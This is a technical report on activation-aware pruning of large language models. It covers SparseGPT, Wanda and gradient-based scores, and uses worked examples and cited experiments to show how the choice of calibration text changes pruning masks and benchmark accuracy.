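# Calibration data in activation-aware pruning of language models, and which behaviours survive

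## Pruning and the calibration set

Pruning makes a trained neural network smaller or faster by setting some of its weights to zero or deleting whole parts of it. The most commonly used pruning methods for large language models are activation-aware. They run a small collection of text, the calibration set, through the model, measure how strongly the text activates each part of the network, and remove the parts that contribute least. In this report, "calibration" does not refer to how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, which is an unrelated meaning of the word in machine learning.

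### Weights, activations and quantization

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token using a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a large table of numbers and passes the result to the next layer. The numbers in the tables are the weights. Training sets them, and they then stay the same whatever the model reads. The numbers that pass through the layers are the activations, which change with every input.

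*SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) reports that a model with 175 billion weights takes up at least 320 gigabytes and needs five of NVIDIA's A100 graphics processors (GPUs) with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Quantization shrinks such a model by storing every weight at lower precision, for example with 3 or 4 bits instead of 16. The method in *GPTQ* (2022) reduced OPT-175B, an open model from Meta, to about 63 gigabytes, small enough for a single A100. Pruning removes weights instead. The share of weights removed is called the sparsity, and the record of which weights stay is called the mask.

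Engineers can prune and quantize a model together. If they remove half the weights, store the rest at 4 bits each and use one bit per position for the mask, the model takes an average of 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 3 bits per weight. Frantar and Alistarh compared OPT models compressed this way with unpruned 3-bit versions of the same size and found the pruned ones more accurate for models with 2.7 billion or more weights.

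### Sparsity patterns and speed

Unstructured pruning removes single weights anywhere in a weight matrix. Semi-structured pruning removes a fixed number of weights from each small block. A 2:4 pattern zeroes two of every four consecutive weights, and a 4:8 pattern zeroes four of every eight. Both give 50% sparsity, but 4:8 is looser because all four zeros may fall in the same half of the block. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, layers or sub-networks.

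Pruning reduces accuracy less when the pattern places fewer restrictions on which weights can be removed. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced the Wanda pruning method in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* and tested it on LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights. The unpruned model averaged 59.99% on seven tests. At 50% sparsity, the average was 54.21% with unstructured pruning, 52.76% with 4:8 and 48.53% with 2:4.

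Hardware favours the opposite order. GPUs multiply full tables quickly, but scattered zeros save them little time because the chip has to look up where each surviving weight sits. *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues, 2021) describes the compromise NVIDIA built into its Ampere GPUs, which have circuits that accept the 2:4 pattern and skip the zeros. For every four 16-bit weights, the chip stores two values and two 2-bit position marks, which take 36 bits instead of 64, and the arithmetic runs up to twice as fast. AMD's MI300 chips have similar circuits, according to *Samoyeds* (2025).

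Measured speedups are smaller than the ceiling. Frantar and Alistarh measured speedups of 1.54 to 1.79 times on single layers of OPT-175B. Sun and colleagues measured about 1.6 times on the layers of a 65-billion-weight LLaMA, but only 1.24 times for LLaMA-7B end to end. Neither team timed 4:8, and *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025), a survey, lists only 2:4 as supported by NVIDIA's sparse circuits. The documentation for llm-compressor's *int4 Weight Quantization of a 2:4 Sparse Model* now includes a warning that vLLM, a program for serving models, has dropped the format that combined 2:4 sparsity with quantization. NVIDIA still describes its Rubin GPU as using 2:4 compression inside the attention computation, but on activations rather than weights.

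For a long time, unstructured sparsity sped up models mainly on CPUs. Frantar and Alistarh ran OPT-2.7B 1.82 times faster at 50% sparsity than the dense model on an 18-core Intel chip. *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models with Moderately Unstructured Sparse Weight Matrices* (2026) presented the first GPU routine to beat dense matrix multiplication at around 50% unstructured sparsity, on chips with high-bandwidth memory. Structured pruning needs no special routine because it leaves a smaller dense matrix, which any chip handles well. It also does the most damage at a given sparsity, so results from different studies are comparable only where both the pattern and the sparsity match.

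### Pruning without retraining

The older way to repair the damage was more training. Mishra and colleagues recommend training the model, pruning it once, and then repeating the entire training run with the mask fixed. This is practical for a small network, but for a language model with billions of weights it means repeating the step that takes the most compute. Sun and colleagues call retraining "rarely affordable" at that scale. Most people who prune an open model also lack its maker's training data and hardware.

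Pruning after training avoids this. Frantar and Alistarh's method, SparseGPT, removes weights and adjusts the remaining ones so that each layer's output on the calibration set changes little. It can prune a 175-billion-weight model in about four hours on one A100. Wanda doesn't adjust the remaining weights, needs only one pass of the calibration set through the model, and is faster than SparseGPT.

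Magnitude pruning, the option that takes the least compute, deletes the smallest weights without using any text. It worked well on earlier, smaller networks but fails on OPT-175B at 50% sparsity. Frantar and Alistarh report an average of 31.10% on five tests, against 70.29% for the dense model and 70.52% for SparseGPT. Sun and colleagues trace the problem to a few activations in large language models that are about a hundred times larger than the typical one. A small weight that multiplies one of these activations can matter more than a large weight that multiplies one near zero, and the only way to find out which activations are large is to run the model on some text.

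A little training after pruning still helps. Sun and colleagues raised their pruned LLaMA-7B from 54.21% to 56.53% with twelve hours of training on one GPU, and to 58.15% with three days on four GPUs. Many studies of calibration data skip this step, which keeps the effect of the texts visible but makes the losses look larger than they would be after further training.

### The usual calibration set

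The standard calibration set is 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, or 262,144 tokens in total. At roughly three quarters of an English word per token, that is a little under 200,000 words, or about a megabyte of text. The sequences are sampled at random from C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which contains about 750 gigabytes of English web text. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), by Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, introduced C4 as training data for a language model, not for pruning.

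The convention started in quantization. *GPTQ*, by Frantar, Alistarh and two colleagues, used 128 random segments of 2,048 tokens from C4. The paper's reason was that C4 is generic web text, so the method would not have seen data specific to the tasks used to evaluate it. Frantar and Alistarh used the same recipe for SparseGPT. The OPT models could take at most 2,048 tokens of input, and Frantar and Alistarh settled on 128 segments after finding that adding more stopped improving results much. Sun and colleagues then used SparseGPT's calibration set for Wanda to make the comparison between the two methods fair.

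These choices were sensible for comparing methods, but none of them was an argument that C4 is the best text to prune with. Frantar and Alistarh repeated one pruning run with five random draws of calibration data and concluded that SparseGPT is "quite robust to the precise calibration data being used". But all five draws came from C4, so the experiment only compared different samples of web pages, and it measured how well the pruned model predicted Wikipedia text. Sun and colleagues ran a similar check on Wanda and reached a similar conclusion.

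The belief that pruning is robust to the choice of calibration data spread further than the evidence for it. *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning* (Williams and Aletras, 2023), which tested this belief, describes it as the general understanding in the field. A year later, *Is C4 Dataset Optimal for Pruning?* (Bandari, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reported that pruning methods still "universally" relied on C4. It adds that this default makes sense for models trained on C4, but that many models were not. Web text is supposed to stand in for a model's training data, but *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning* (Williams, Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2024) notes that developers increasingly withhold that data, so outsiders cannot check how good the substitute is. Despite this criticism, *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*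 (Xu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) still names C4 and Wikipedia as the common defaults, and keeps to 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens in its own work.

### How researchers judge a pruned model

The quickest measure is perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens, let p(t) be the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came at position t. Then

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(t) ).

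Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The usual test text is WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. The dense LLaMA-7B has a perplexity of 5.68 on it, and Sun and colleagues' version at 50% unstructured sparsity has 7.26. The measure takes little compute and gives stable results, but it averages over every token of encyclopedia prose, and a model may predict such prose well even if it has lost other abilities.

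Researchers therefore add benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. In most multiple-choice benchmarks, the testing software compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options and takes the most probable one as the model's answer. In generation tasks, the model has to write the answer itself, often over many steps, and one mistake can make the result wrong.

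| Benchmark | Task | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA | School science questions | About 25% |
| MMLU | Exam questions from many subjects | 25% |
| HellaSwag | Pick the likeliest continuation of a passage | 25% |
| RACE | Questions about a given passage | 25% |
| CommonsenseQA | Questions that need everyday knowledge | 20% |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions | About 50% |
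| PIQA | Pick the workable way to do a physical task | 50% |
| WinoGrande | Fill a blank with one of two options | 50% |
| RTE | Decide whether one sentence follows from another | About 50% |
| StoryCloze | Pick the right ending of a short story | 50% |
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | Near 0 |
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions without options | Near 0 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems of two to eight steps | Near 0 |
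| SVAMP, MAWPS | Other school mathematics problems, many of them shorter | Near 0 |
| Minerva | Harder mathematics problems | Near 0 |
| HumanEval, MBPP | Write a short program that passes a set of tests | Near 0 |

Dense models score differently before pruning, so many comparisons use retention, which is the pruned model's score divided by the dense model's score. Xu and colleagues compute retention for each benchmark, average it within each of four groups (general, commonsense, code and mathematics), and then average the groups. For the LLaMA-7B figures above, the seven-test means give a retention of 54.21 / 59.99, or about 90%.

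Retention overstates how much ability survives pruning on multiple-choice benchmarks, because guessing also earns points. On MMLU, Sun and colleagues report 39.85% for the dense LLaMA-7B and 33.49% for the pruned one, a retention of 84%. Subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing leaves the pruned model with 8.49 of the dense model's 14.85 points, or 57%. A model that had lost everything relevant to WinoGrande would still show a retention of about 70% by guessing, while the same loss on GSM8K or HumanEval would give a retention near zero. Guessing therefore explains some of why commonsense scores hold up better than mathematics or code scores in the pruning literature.

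### What the pages leave out

Raffel and colleagues filtered a web crawl from April 2019 to get clean English prose. They removed every page with a curly bracket, because the bracket is common in program code and rare in ordinary writing. They also removed every page that contained a word from a list of obscene terms or that their software did not rate as English with at least 99% probability. Some code and foreign phrases must have slipped through, but a random draw of 128 sequences will contain very little of either. The crawl also predates the chat assistants that people now expect to refuse harmful requests.

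People who deploy a pruned model may want it to write code, answer in Arabic, summarise a political argument fairly or refuse a dangerous request. If the pruning method uses only a few hundred pages of clean English to choose which weights to remove, what happens to the behaviours that text doesn't exercise?

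## How calibration inputs decide which weights are removed

A calibration set affects pruning only through the statistics that a method computes from it, so its effect on which weights are removed can be traced by hand. Magnitude pruning computes no such statistics, Wanda computes one for each input of a layer, SparseGPT computes one for each pair of inputs, and gradient-based methods compute one for each weight.

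### Magnitude pruning

Each output of a layer is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and the weights for each output form one row of the weight matrix. Magnitude pruning ranks weights by their absolute value, |w|, usually across the whole layer, so it always removes the same weights from a given model at a given sparsity.

Magnitude pruning ignores differences in input size, and how much this matters varies between language models. Sun and colleagues measured 62.74% on their seven tests for LLaMA-65B pruned this way to 50% sparsity, against 66.97% for the dense model. With OPT-13B, the method failed at only 20% sparsity, where perplexity on WikiText rose from 10.13 to about 9,000.

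### Wanda

Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the size of the input it acts on:

S_ij = |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖₂

Here W_ij is the weight that connects input j to output i, and ‖X_j‖₂ is the L2 norm of input j. Wanda computes this norm by squaring input j's value at every token of the calibration set, adding up the squares and taking the square root. It then ranks the weights within each row and, at 50% sparsity, deletes the lower half of every row. The calibration text affects the ranking only through the norms, which are the same for every row.

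Suppose a row has the weights 0.9, 0.5, −0.4 and 0.3, and the norms of its four inputs are 1, 2, 1 and 4 on web text but 3, 1, 4 and 1 on program code. These numbers are invented to make the effect easy to see.

| Weight | Size | Norm on web text | Score on web text | Norm on code | Score on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 4 | 1.6 |
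| 4 | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.3 |

At 50% sparsity, Wanda removes weights 1 and 3 if it calibrates on web text, and weights 2 and 4 if it calibrates on code. Magnitude pruning removes weights 3 and 4 in either case. If the inputs are uncorrelated, deleting a weight adds the square of its score to the squared error of the output. Dividing that error by the total squared size of the output gives the share of the signal that each mask loses:

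| Source of the mask | Signal lost on web text | Signal lost on code |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda, web text | 28% | 97% |
| Wanda, code | 72% | 3% |
| Magnitude | 47% | 26% |

The web mask is the best of the three on web text, but it removes nearly all of the output on code, where even magnitude pruning does much better. The effect is milder in a real model because each row has thousands of weights and two real texts rarely differ this much.

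Wanda ranks weight 1 above weight 2 when ‖X₁‖ / ‖X₂‖ is greater than |w₂| / |w₁|. Changing the calibration text reverses their order only if it moves the ratio of the input norms past the ratio of the weights. Doubling every norm leaves the ranking unchanged, and a weight whose score is far from its row's cutoff stays on the same side of it under almost any text. The calibration set matters for weights near the cutoff and for inputs whose relative norms vary a lot between kinds of text.

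Because the norm adds up squares, a small amount of text can also have a large influence if it activates an input strongly. In the example, replacing 3% of the web tokens with code is enough to keep weight 1, and Wanda removes weight 2 instead. Keeping weight 3 as well takes about 35% code. A calibration set with a little code may protect only some of the weights that matter for code.

Ranking weights within rows also lets the calibration text influence which ones are removed. Sun and colleagues tried ranking together all the weights that share an input, using LLaMA-7B at 50% sparsity. Every weight in such a group has the same input norm, so only the size of the weight affects its rank. Magnitude, Wanda and SparseGPT scores all gave a perplexity of 8.86, which was also the best result any grouping achieved without calibration data. Wanda's usual ranking within rows gave 7.26, against 5.68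 for the dense model, so using calibration text roughly halved the increase in perplexity from pruning.

### SparseGPT

SparseGPT also changes the weights it keeps. For each layer, it looks for a mask M and new weights Ŵ that minimise

‖WX − (M ⊙ Ŵ)X‖²

where W is the original weight matrix, X holds the layer's inputs at every calibration token, and the symbol ⊙ means that the mask sets the removed weights to zero. The expression is the squared difference between the layer's output before and after pruning. It covers only the calibration text and places no limit on how much the output may change for other inputs.

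Finding the best mask and the best weights together is not feasible for a large layer. Frantar and Alistarh therefore build on Optimal Brain Surgeon, a pruning method from 1993 that gives exact formulas for removing one weight at a time. The formulas use the matrix H = XXᵀ, whose entry for inputs j and k is the sum of x_j × x_k over all calibration tokens. The diagonal entries are the squares of Wanda's norms. The other entries record how the inputs vary together. Removing weight w_m from a row costs

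ε_m = w_m² / [H⁻¹]_mm

and the best adjustment to the rest of the row is

δ_m = −(w_m / [H⁻¹]_mm) × (column m of H⁻¹).

If other inputs predict input m well, [H⁻¹]_mm is large and removing the weight on input m adds little error, because the surviving weights can make up for most of its contribution.

For example, a row might have two weights, both equal to 1. Its inputs, x₁ and x₂, each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation on the calibration text is 0.8. Averaged over tokens, H has ones on its diagonal and 0.8 in the other two positions, so [H⁻¹]₂₂ is 1/0.36. Removing the second weight and updating the first therefore gives a squared error of 0.36, compared with 1.00 without the update. The update increases the first weight by 0.8, to 1.8. The row's output changes from x₁ + x₂ to 1.8x₁, which is a good substitute as long as x₂ tends to be about 0.8 times x₁.

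SparseGPT works through the columns of a full matrix from left to right. It selects the weights to remove in blocks of 128 columns, and after each removal it updates only the weights in columns further to the right. When it scores the weights in a later block, they have already been adjusted to compensate for earlier removals. The calibration text therefore influences the mask both through H and through these earlier updates, which also depend on H.

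Sun and colleagues show that Wanda's score is a simplified version of ε_m. If every off-diagonal entry of H is zero, ε_m equals the square of Wanda's score. In the two-weight example, Wanda would give both weights the same score, remove one and leave the other at 1.

Ignoring correlations makes Wanda somewhat less accurate in principle, but it leaves far less to estimate. Most weight matrices in LLaMA-7B have 4,096 inputs, so Wanda needs 4,096 norms for each, while H has about 8.4 million distinct entries. A single sequence of 2,048 tokens is too short to make H invertible, and SparseGPT can run on it only because Frantar and Alistarh add a small constant to H's diagonal, a step they call dampening. When Sun and colleagues calibrated on one sequence, the pruned LLaMA-7B had a perplexity of 10.22 with SparseGPT and 7.46 with Wanda. With 128 sequences, both methods reached 7.26.

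### Overfitting through compensation

The repair in the two-weight example depends on a correlation of 0.8. If the model is then used on text where the two inputs are uncorrelated, the surviving weight of 1.8 is too large, because x₁ no longer helps predict x₂. The squared error is 1 for the missing input plus 0.8² for the excess on x₁, or 1.64. Leaving the weight at 1 would give an error of 1. For a correlation of r on the new text, the error after the repair is 1.64 − 1.6r, so the repair reduces the error when r is above 0.4 and increases it when r is below 0.4.

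The correlation between inputs on new text might differ from the one in H because the calibration sample may be too small to estimate it accurately, or because the new text may be of a different kind. Adding more web pages to the sample would reduce the sampling error, but it wouldn't give SparseGPT the correlations between inputs on code.

Shin, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Pruning Large Language Models*, measured overfitting in a real model. They pruned LLaMA-7B to 50% sparsity, calibrating on 256 C4 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and then adjusted the surviving weights with increasingly thorough methods. The simplest method matched the output of one layer at a time. The others matched the output of a whole block, which is a group of layers that the model repeats many times, or of two neighbouring blocks together. These are the results for SparseGPT's mask:

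| What the adjustment matches | Error on calibration text | Mean perplexity on three texts | Mean accuracy on seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 2.86 | 9.67 | 55.49% |
| One block | 1.24 | 9.06 | 54.76% |
| One block, with inputs from the dense model | 0.48 | 8.86 | 54.94% |
| Two overlapping blocks, with inputs from the dense model | 0.37 | 8.99 | 55.07% |

Most of the extra fitting improved perplexity. At the last step, however, the error on the calibration text fell from 0.48 to 0.37 while the error on Wikipedia text rose from 2.30 to 2.53. Shin and colleagues saw the same pattern with Wanda's mask and with magnitude pruning, but in the much smaller OPT-125M both errors fell. They attribute the pattern to large models having far more weights to adjust than the calibration set can determine. They reduced the problem by calibrating on text generated by the model itself.

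The measured overfitting is small, but C4 and Wikipedia are both edited or semi-edited English prose, so the experiment provides little evidence of how the adjusted weights would behave on code or Arabic, where the correlations could differ much more. Judging the repair by its own objective could also be misleading, because the error on the calibration text fell by 87% from the first row to the last without any improvement in accuracy on the seven tests.

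Whether compensation is worth this risk depends on the sparsity. Sun and colleagues added a weight update to Wanda's mask for LLaMA-7B and found no benefit at 50% unstructured sparsity, where perplexity went from 7.26 to 7.32. With the stricter 2:4 pattern, perplexity improved slightly, from 11.53 to 10.89. At 70% sparsity it improved from 84.50 to 29.65, although a model with a perplexity near 30 is of little use. Compensation helps most when pruning removes so many weights that the remaining ones must make up for them, and the result then depends most heavily on correlations in the calibration text.

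Xu and colleagues found that, at 60% sparsity, changing the calibration set made a much larger difference under SparseGPT than under Wanda. They suggest this is because SparseGPT also uses the calibration data to update the remaining weights, but note that the gap alone does not establish the cause. Testing the idea would require separately varying the text used to choose which weights to remove and the text used to compute the updates.

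### Gradient-based scores

Wanda and SparseGPT score a weight by its effect on the output of its own layer, which may be a poor guide to its effect on the model's predictions. A weight's gradient measures the effect on predictions more directly. It is the rate at which the model's prediction error changes when the weight changes slightly. Calibration text supplies both the inputs and the correct answers for computing it. A gradient-based method runs the text through the model, compares each prediction with the token that actually came next, and works backwards through the layers.

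Das, Ranjan and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Size*, introduced GBLM-Pruner, which adds a gradient term to Wanda's score:

S_ij = α × |W_ij| × ‖G_ij‖ + |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖₂

G_ij is the list of gradients for one weight, one per calibration sample, and ‖G_ij‖ is its norm. Taking the norm prevents a positive gradient on one sample from cancelling a negative one on another. The constant α compensates for gradients being much smaller than activations. GBLM-Pruner compares weights within rows, as Wanda does, and leaves the remaining weights unchanged.

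Das and colleagues motivate the score by extending the Optimal Brain Surgeon formulas to include gradients. The derivation gives a different expression, (w × ‖x‖)² − w × g, but they chose the final form because it worked better in experiments. They report that it outperforms Wanda and magnitude pruning, with relative gains of up to 11.19% on coding tasks, and is competitive with SparseGPT.

The gradient term in GBLM-Pruner gives the calibration text more control over the ranking than it has in Wanda. Wanda uses the same activation norm to score two weights that act on the same input, so changing the text cannot alter their relative scores. Their gradients can differ, so GBLM-Pruner may rank the smaller weight higher on one text and lower on another. Researchers disagree on what a large gradient implies. GBLM-Pruner tends to keep weights with high gradients, but *Less Is More?* (Huang, Fayek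 and Zhang, 2025) proposes a score that removes weights with high gradients and low activations.

### Scores for larger structures

A method that removes whole structures has to give many weights a single score. *LLM-Pruner* (Ma, Fang and Wang, 2023) first finds the parts of the model that depend on each other. Removing a neuron, for example, makes its input and output weights useless, so LLM-Pruner treats them as one group and removes them together. To score a group, it estimates how much removing each weight would change the prediction error on the calibration text, mainly by multiplying the weight by its gradient, and then combines these estimates, for instance by adding them.

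Ma and colleagues used a calibration set of ten 128-token passages from BookCorpus, a collection of books. The set's 1,280 tokens are about 1/200 of the standard amount for SparseGPT and Wanda. They argue that gradients are informative here because the passages did not come from the model's training data, on which the gradient would be close to zero. This argument is incomplete because training brings only the average gradient over the whole corpus close to zero, and ten passages from that corpus would still have nonzero gradients.

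Even this small amount of calibration text helped. Ma and colleagues removed 20% of LLaMA-7B and measured its accuracy on seven tests before any further training. The unpruned model scored 63.25% under the same conditions. Accuracy fell to 42.65% when they removed the groups with the smallest weights, and to 52.69% when they removed groups at random. With the better gradient-based scores, which use the calibration text, accuracy was just under 57%, about four points higher than with random removal.

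Other structured methods use activations alone. FLAP scores a neuron by how much its activation fluctuates across the calibration set, and methods for mixture-of-experts models score whole experts. A common way to choose entire blocks is to measure the angle between a block's input and output, on the assumption that a block matters little if it barely changes the direction of the activations. Block scores need a fair amount of text to stabilise, even though they average over a lot of computation. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) introduces another block score and tests it on LLaMA-3-8B with web text, general instructions, mathematics and code. The scores began to converge at about 500 samples, roughly four times the usual number of sequences. The sets of relevant and irrelevant blocks then stayed consistent up to 3,000 samples.

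### How earlier layers affect later ones

Wanda and SparseGPT prune one layer, run the calibration text through the pruned version, and use the resulting activations to score the next layer, rather than gathering all their statistics from the dense model. The inputs X in the formulas therefore depend on every pruning decision made so far. Frantar and Alistarh adopted this layer-by-layer order partly because it needs much less memory.

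Changing the calibration text can therefore change a late layer's mask even if that layer responds to both texts in the same way. The two texts produce different masks in the early layers, so later layers receive different activations, and their norms and correlations change. In the Wanda example, a web mask that removed weights 1 and 3 would pass on very little of the code signal, and pruning later layers differently could not restore what was lost.

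This order affects SparseGPT's objective too. The target at each layer is the output that the original weights would produce from inputs already distorted by earlier pruning, so SparseGPT can match the target well and still move away from the dense model's output. Shin and colleagues tested taking the inputs from the dense model instead (compare the second and third rows of their results above). The error at the final block fell from 1.24 to 0.48, and mean perplexity improved from 9.06 to 8.86. Wanda's mask gained about as much from the change.

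Pruning mistakes may also do the most harm in the late layers. Frantar and Alistarh applied the 2:4 pattern to two thirds of the layers in the open models OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B, leaving a different third dense each time. Both models were most accurate when the last third stayed dense.

### How much the masks overlap

Jaccard similarity is a common measure of the overlap between two masks. It divides the number of weights that both masks keep by the number that at least one keeps, so it is 1 for identical masks and 0 for masks that keep none of the same weights. Two random masks overlap by chance, and *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026), a study of pruning during training, gives their expected similarity as (1 − s) / (1 + s) for a sparsity s, which is 0.33 at 50% sparsity and 0.25 at 60%. In the Wanda example, the web and code masks have a similarity of 0, which is below chance.

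Chance is too low a baseline for judging the similarity of two pruning masks for a language model. Any two Wanda masks of the same model are computed partly from the same weight sizes, so they will agree on many weights even if the calibration texts have nothing in common. A similarity of 0.6 at 50% sparsity would be well above chance, but each mask would still have removed a quarter of the weights that the other kept.

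In *GPrune-LLM*, Liu, Saxena and colleagues (2026) measured how the calibration text changes the importance of neurons in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. They ranked each layer's neurons by an activation-based score and compared the rankings from different texts. Two samples from the same source gave nearly identical rankings, with a median correlation of 0.98. The correlation fell to 0.62 between WikiText and the Penn Treebank, which is largely newspaper text.

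If the two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution, these correlations can be converted into a rough overlap. At 50% sparsity, the two masks share about 94% of their surviving neurons when the correlation is 0.98 (a Jaccard similarity of 0.88) and about 72% when it is 0.62 (a Jaccard similarity of 0.56). This drop is larger than one might expect, since both sources are English prose. Part of it could come from formatting, because the usual version of the Penn Treebank has no punctuation.

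Individual neurons varied widely around these averages, with some keeping almost the same rank on both texts and others moving a long way. Liu and colleagues used this to build GPrune-LLM, a pruning method that compares neurons of similar stability with each other. At 50% sparsity in LLaMA2-7B, it kept 35% of the least stable fifth of the neuron groups, compared with 44% for FLAP. Average accuracy was 4.88 points higher than with FLAP alone. GPrune-LLM also uses the second text to learn how much to remove from each group, so the gain does not come only from protecting stable neurons.

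The choice of pruning algorithm can considerably change what is removed, even when the calibration text is the same. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) compares seven search algorithms for removing seven or nine whole layers from LLaMA3 8B. With the calibration setup fixed, it reports mean Jaccard similarities between 0.47 and 0.67 for the sets of removed layers, against roughly 0.12 to 0.16 for random choices from the model's 32 layers.

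Pruning masks with low overlap can still produce models that behave similarly. Weights close to the cutoff have similar scores, so exchanging one for another may barely affect the output, whereas removing a few weights that coding depends on could affect it greatly. Either kind of difference can produce the same Jaccard similarity between two masks, so only testing the pruned models can distinguish them.

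## How much results vary with the sample, its size and its source

Two quite different masks can produce similar models, so researchers measure the effect of calibration text by pruning the same model many times with different texts and testing every copy. Most of the large experiments are early work from 2023 and 2024. They test models of that period, such as LLaMA-7B, mainly with multiple-choice questions.

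### Random draws from one source

Williams and Aletras ran the first extensive experiment. They compressed nine models, three sizes each of LLaMA, OPT and Vicuna (a chat model based on LLaMA). They used four methods on each model: SparseGPT and Wanda with the 2:4 pattern, and two quantization methods, GPTQ and SpQR. They drew ten non-overlapping calibration sets of the standard size from each of five sources: C4, Wikipedia, CNN and Daily Mail news articles, RedPajama (an open reproduction of LLaMA's training data) and RefinedWeb (a strictly filtered web collection). The 50 sets gave 4 × 9 × 50 = 1,800 compressed models, half of them pruned. They ran every model on ten benchmarks and measured its perplexity on WikiText.

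Some scores varied a lot between calibration sets drawn from the same source. With SparseGPT on LLaMA-7B, ten sets drawn from C4 gave accuracies from 52.7% to 61.7% on RTE and from 66.4% to 73.0% on BoolQ.

Part of this spread comes from the small size of the tests. RTE has only 277 questions, so a difference of 9 points is 25 questions. BoolQ has 3,270, so 6.6 points is about 216 questions. If ten equally good models differed only by chance, and any two of them disagreed on a fifth of the questions, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 1.9 points on RTE and 0.6 on BoolQ. Williams and Aletras measured 2.4 on RTE and 1.9 on BoolQ. The RTE spread is close to what chance could produce, but the BoolQ spread is about three times as large as chance would produce and probably reflects real differences between the pruned models.

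Differences between calibration samples mostly cancel out when the benchmarks are averaged. Across the ten samples drawn from C4, the mean over all ten benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.4 points. This is close to the 0.37 points expected from the separate standard deviations if the benchmarks varied independently, so a sample that gives a good BoolQ score does not tend to give better scores on the other benchmarks. RTE and BoolQ contribute about two thirds of the variance.

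Later experiments also found that changing the calibration sample had small effects on averages. *OPTIMA* (2025), which introduces a way of adjusting the weights left after pruning, used five draws from C4 on a LLaMA 3.2 model with 1 billion weights. At 50% unstructured sparsity, the six-task average had a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points across these draws. *SHIFT-LLM* (2026) corrects a model's activations after whole layers are removed, and its correction added 4.44 points with one calibration draw and 5.09 with another.

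Differences of this size still matter when researchers compare pruning methods, because a new method may lead by a point or less. Liu and colleagues pruned LLaMA2-7B with their structured method, GPrune-LLM, using three random seeds, and its average accuracy ranged from 45.65% to 47.22%. It beat the strongest competing method on every seed, but its mean lead of 1.13 points was smaller than the 1.57-point range between seeds. Many researchers don't run such a check. *PALS* (2026), which sets a separate sparsity for each layer, relies on a statistical argument and on the stability that Sun and colleagues reported for Wanda, and leaves a direct test to future work.

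### Differences between sources

The source of the text had a larger effect than the draw, at least with SparseGPT. These are some of the mean accuracies that Williams and Aletras report, each averaged over ten benchmarks and ten draws:

| Calibration source | SparseGPT, LLaMA-7B | SparseGPT, Vicuna-7B | Wanda, LLaMA-7B | Wanda, OPT-6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (dense model) | 64.3% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 57.4% |
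| C4 | 53.9% | 55.7% | 52.4% | 50.6% |
| CNN and Daily Mail | 52.5% | 52.7% | 52.4% | 49.6% |
| RedPajama | 53.3% | 55.5% | 52.7% | 50.5% |
| RefinedWeb | 54.0% | 56.3% | 52.2% | 50.8% |
| Wikipedia | 52.0% | 54.3% | 52.4% | 48.9% |

Vicuna-7B lost 8.0 points of accuracy when Williams and Aletras calibrated SparseGPT on RefinedWeb and 11.6 when they used news articles. Each figure is a mean over ten calibration samples, with a random error of about 0.2 points or less, which is too small to explain the 3.6-point gap. Across the nine models they pruned with SparseGPT, RefinedWeb gave the highest accuracy for eight and Wikipedia gave the lowest for eight.

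With Wanda on LLaMA-7B, mean scores across calibration sources ranged only from 52.2% to 52.7%, and the ranking of the sources depends on RTE, a small benchmark. Without RTE, C4 comes first, and RedPajama and RefinedWeb differ by 0.03 points. Wanda was less stable on all three OPT models, where the best and worst sources differed by about two points.

Effects can be larger on single benchmarks, even those with enough questions to be reliable. LAMBADA has 5,153 passages, and the dense LLaMA-13B got 71.1% of them right. After pruning with SparseGPT, it got 61.6% right with RefinedWeb as the calibration source and 53.9% with Wikipedia. The standard deviation between draws was less than one point for either source.

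Choosing calibration data by perplexity can lower accuracy. Under SparseGPT, Wikipedia gave the best WikiText perplexity for all six LLaMA and Vicuna models, presumably because WikiText is made of Wikipedia articles. It also gave the lowest accuracy for five of them. *GRASPrune* (2026), a structured pruning method, shows a similar effect on LLaMA-2-7B. Using the Penn Treebank instead of WikiText to rescale the pruned model cut perplexity on the Penn Treebank from 48.18 to 14.93 but lowered average accuracy from 61.4% to 58.6%.

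Accuracy can vary widely between calibration samples even when perplexity is stable. When SparseGPT pruned Vicuna-7B with each of ten samples of news articles, perplexity averaged 12.72 with a standard deviation of 0.18, but BoolQ accuracy ranged from 57.0% to 71.6%. The early claims that pruning is robust to calibration data relied on perplexity.

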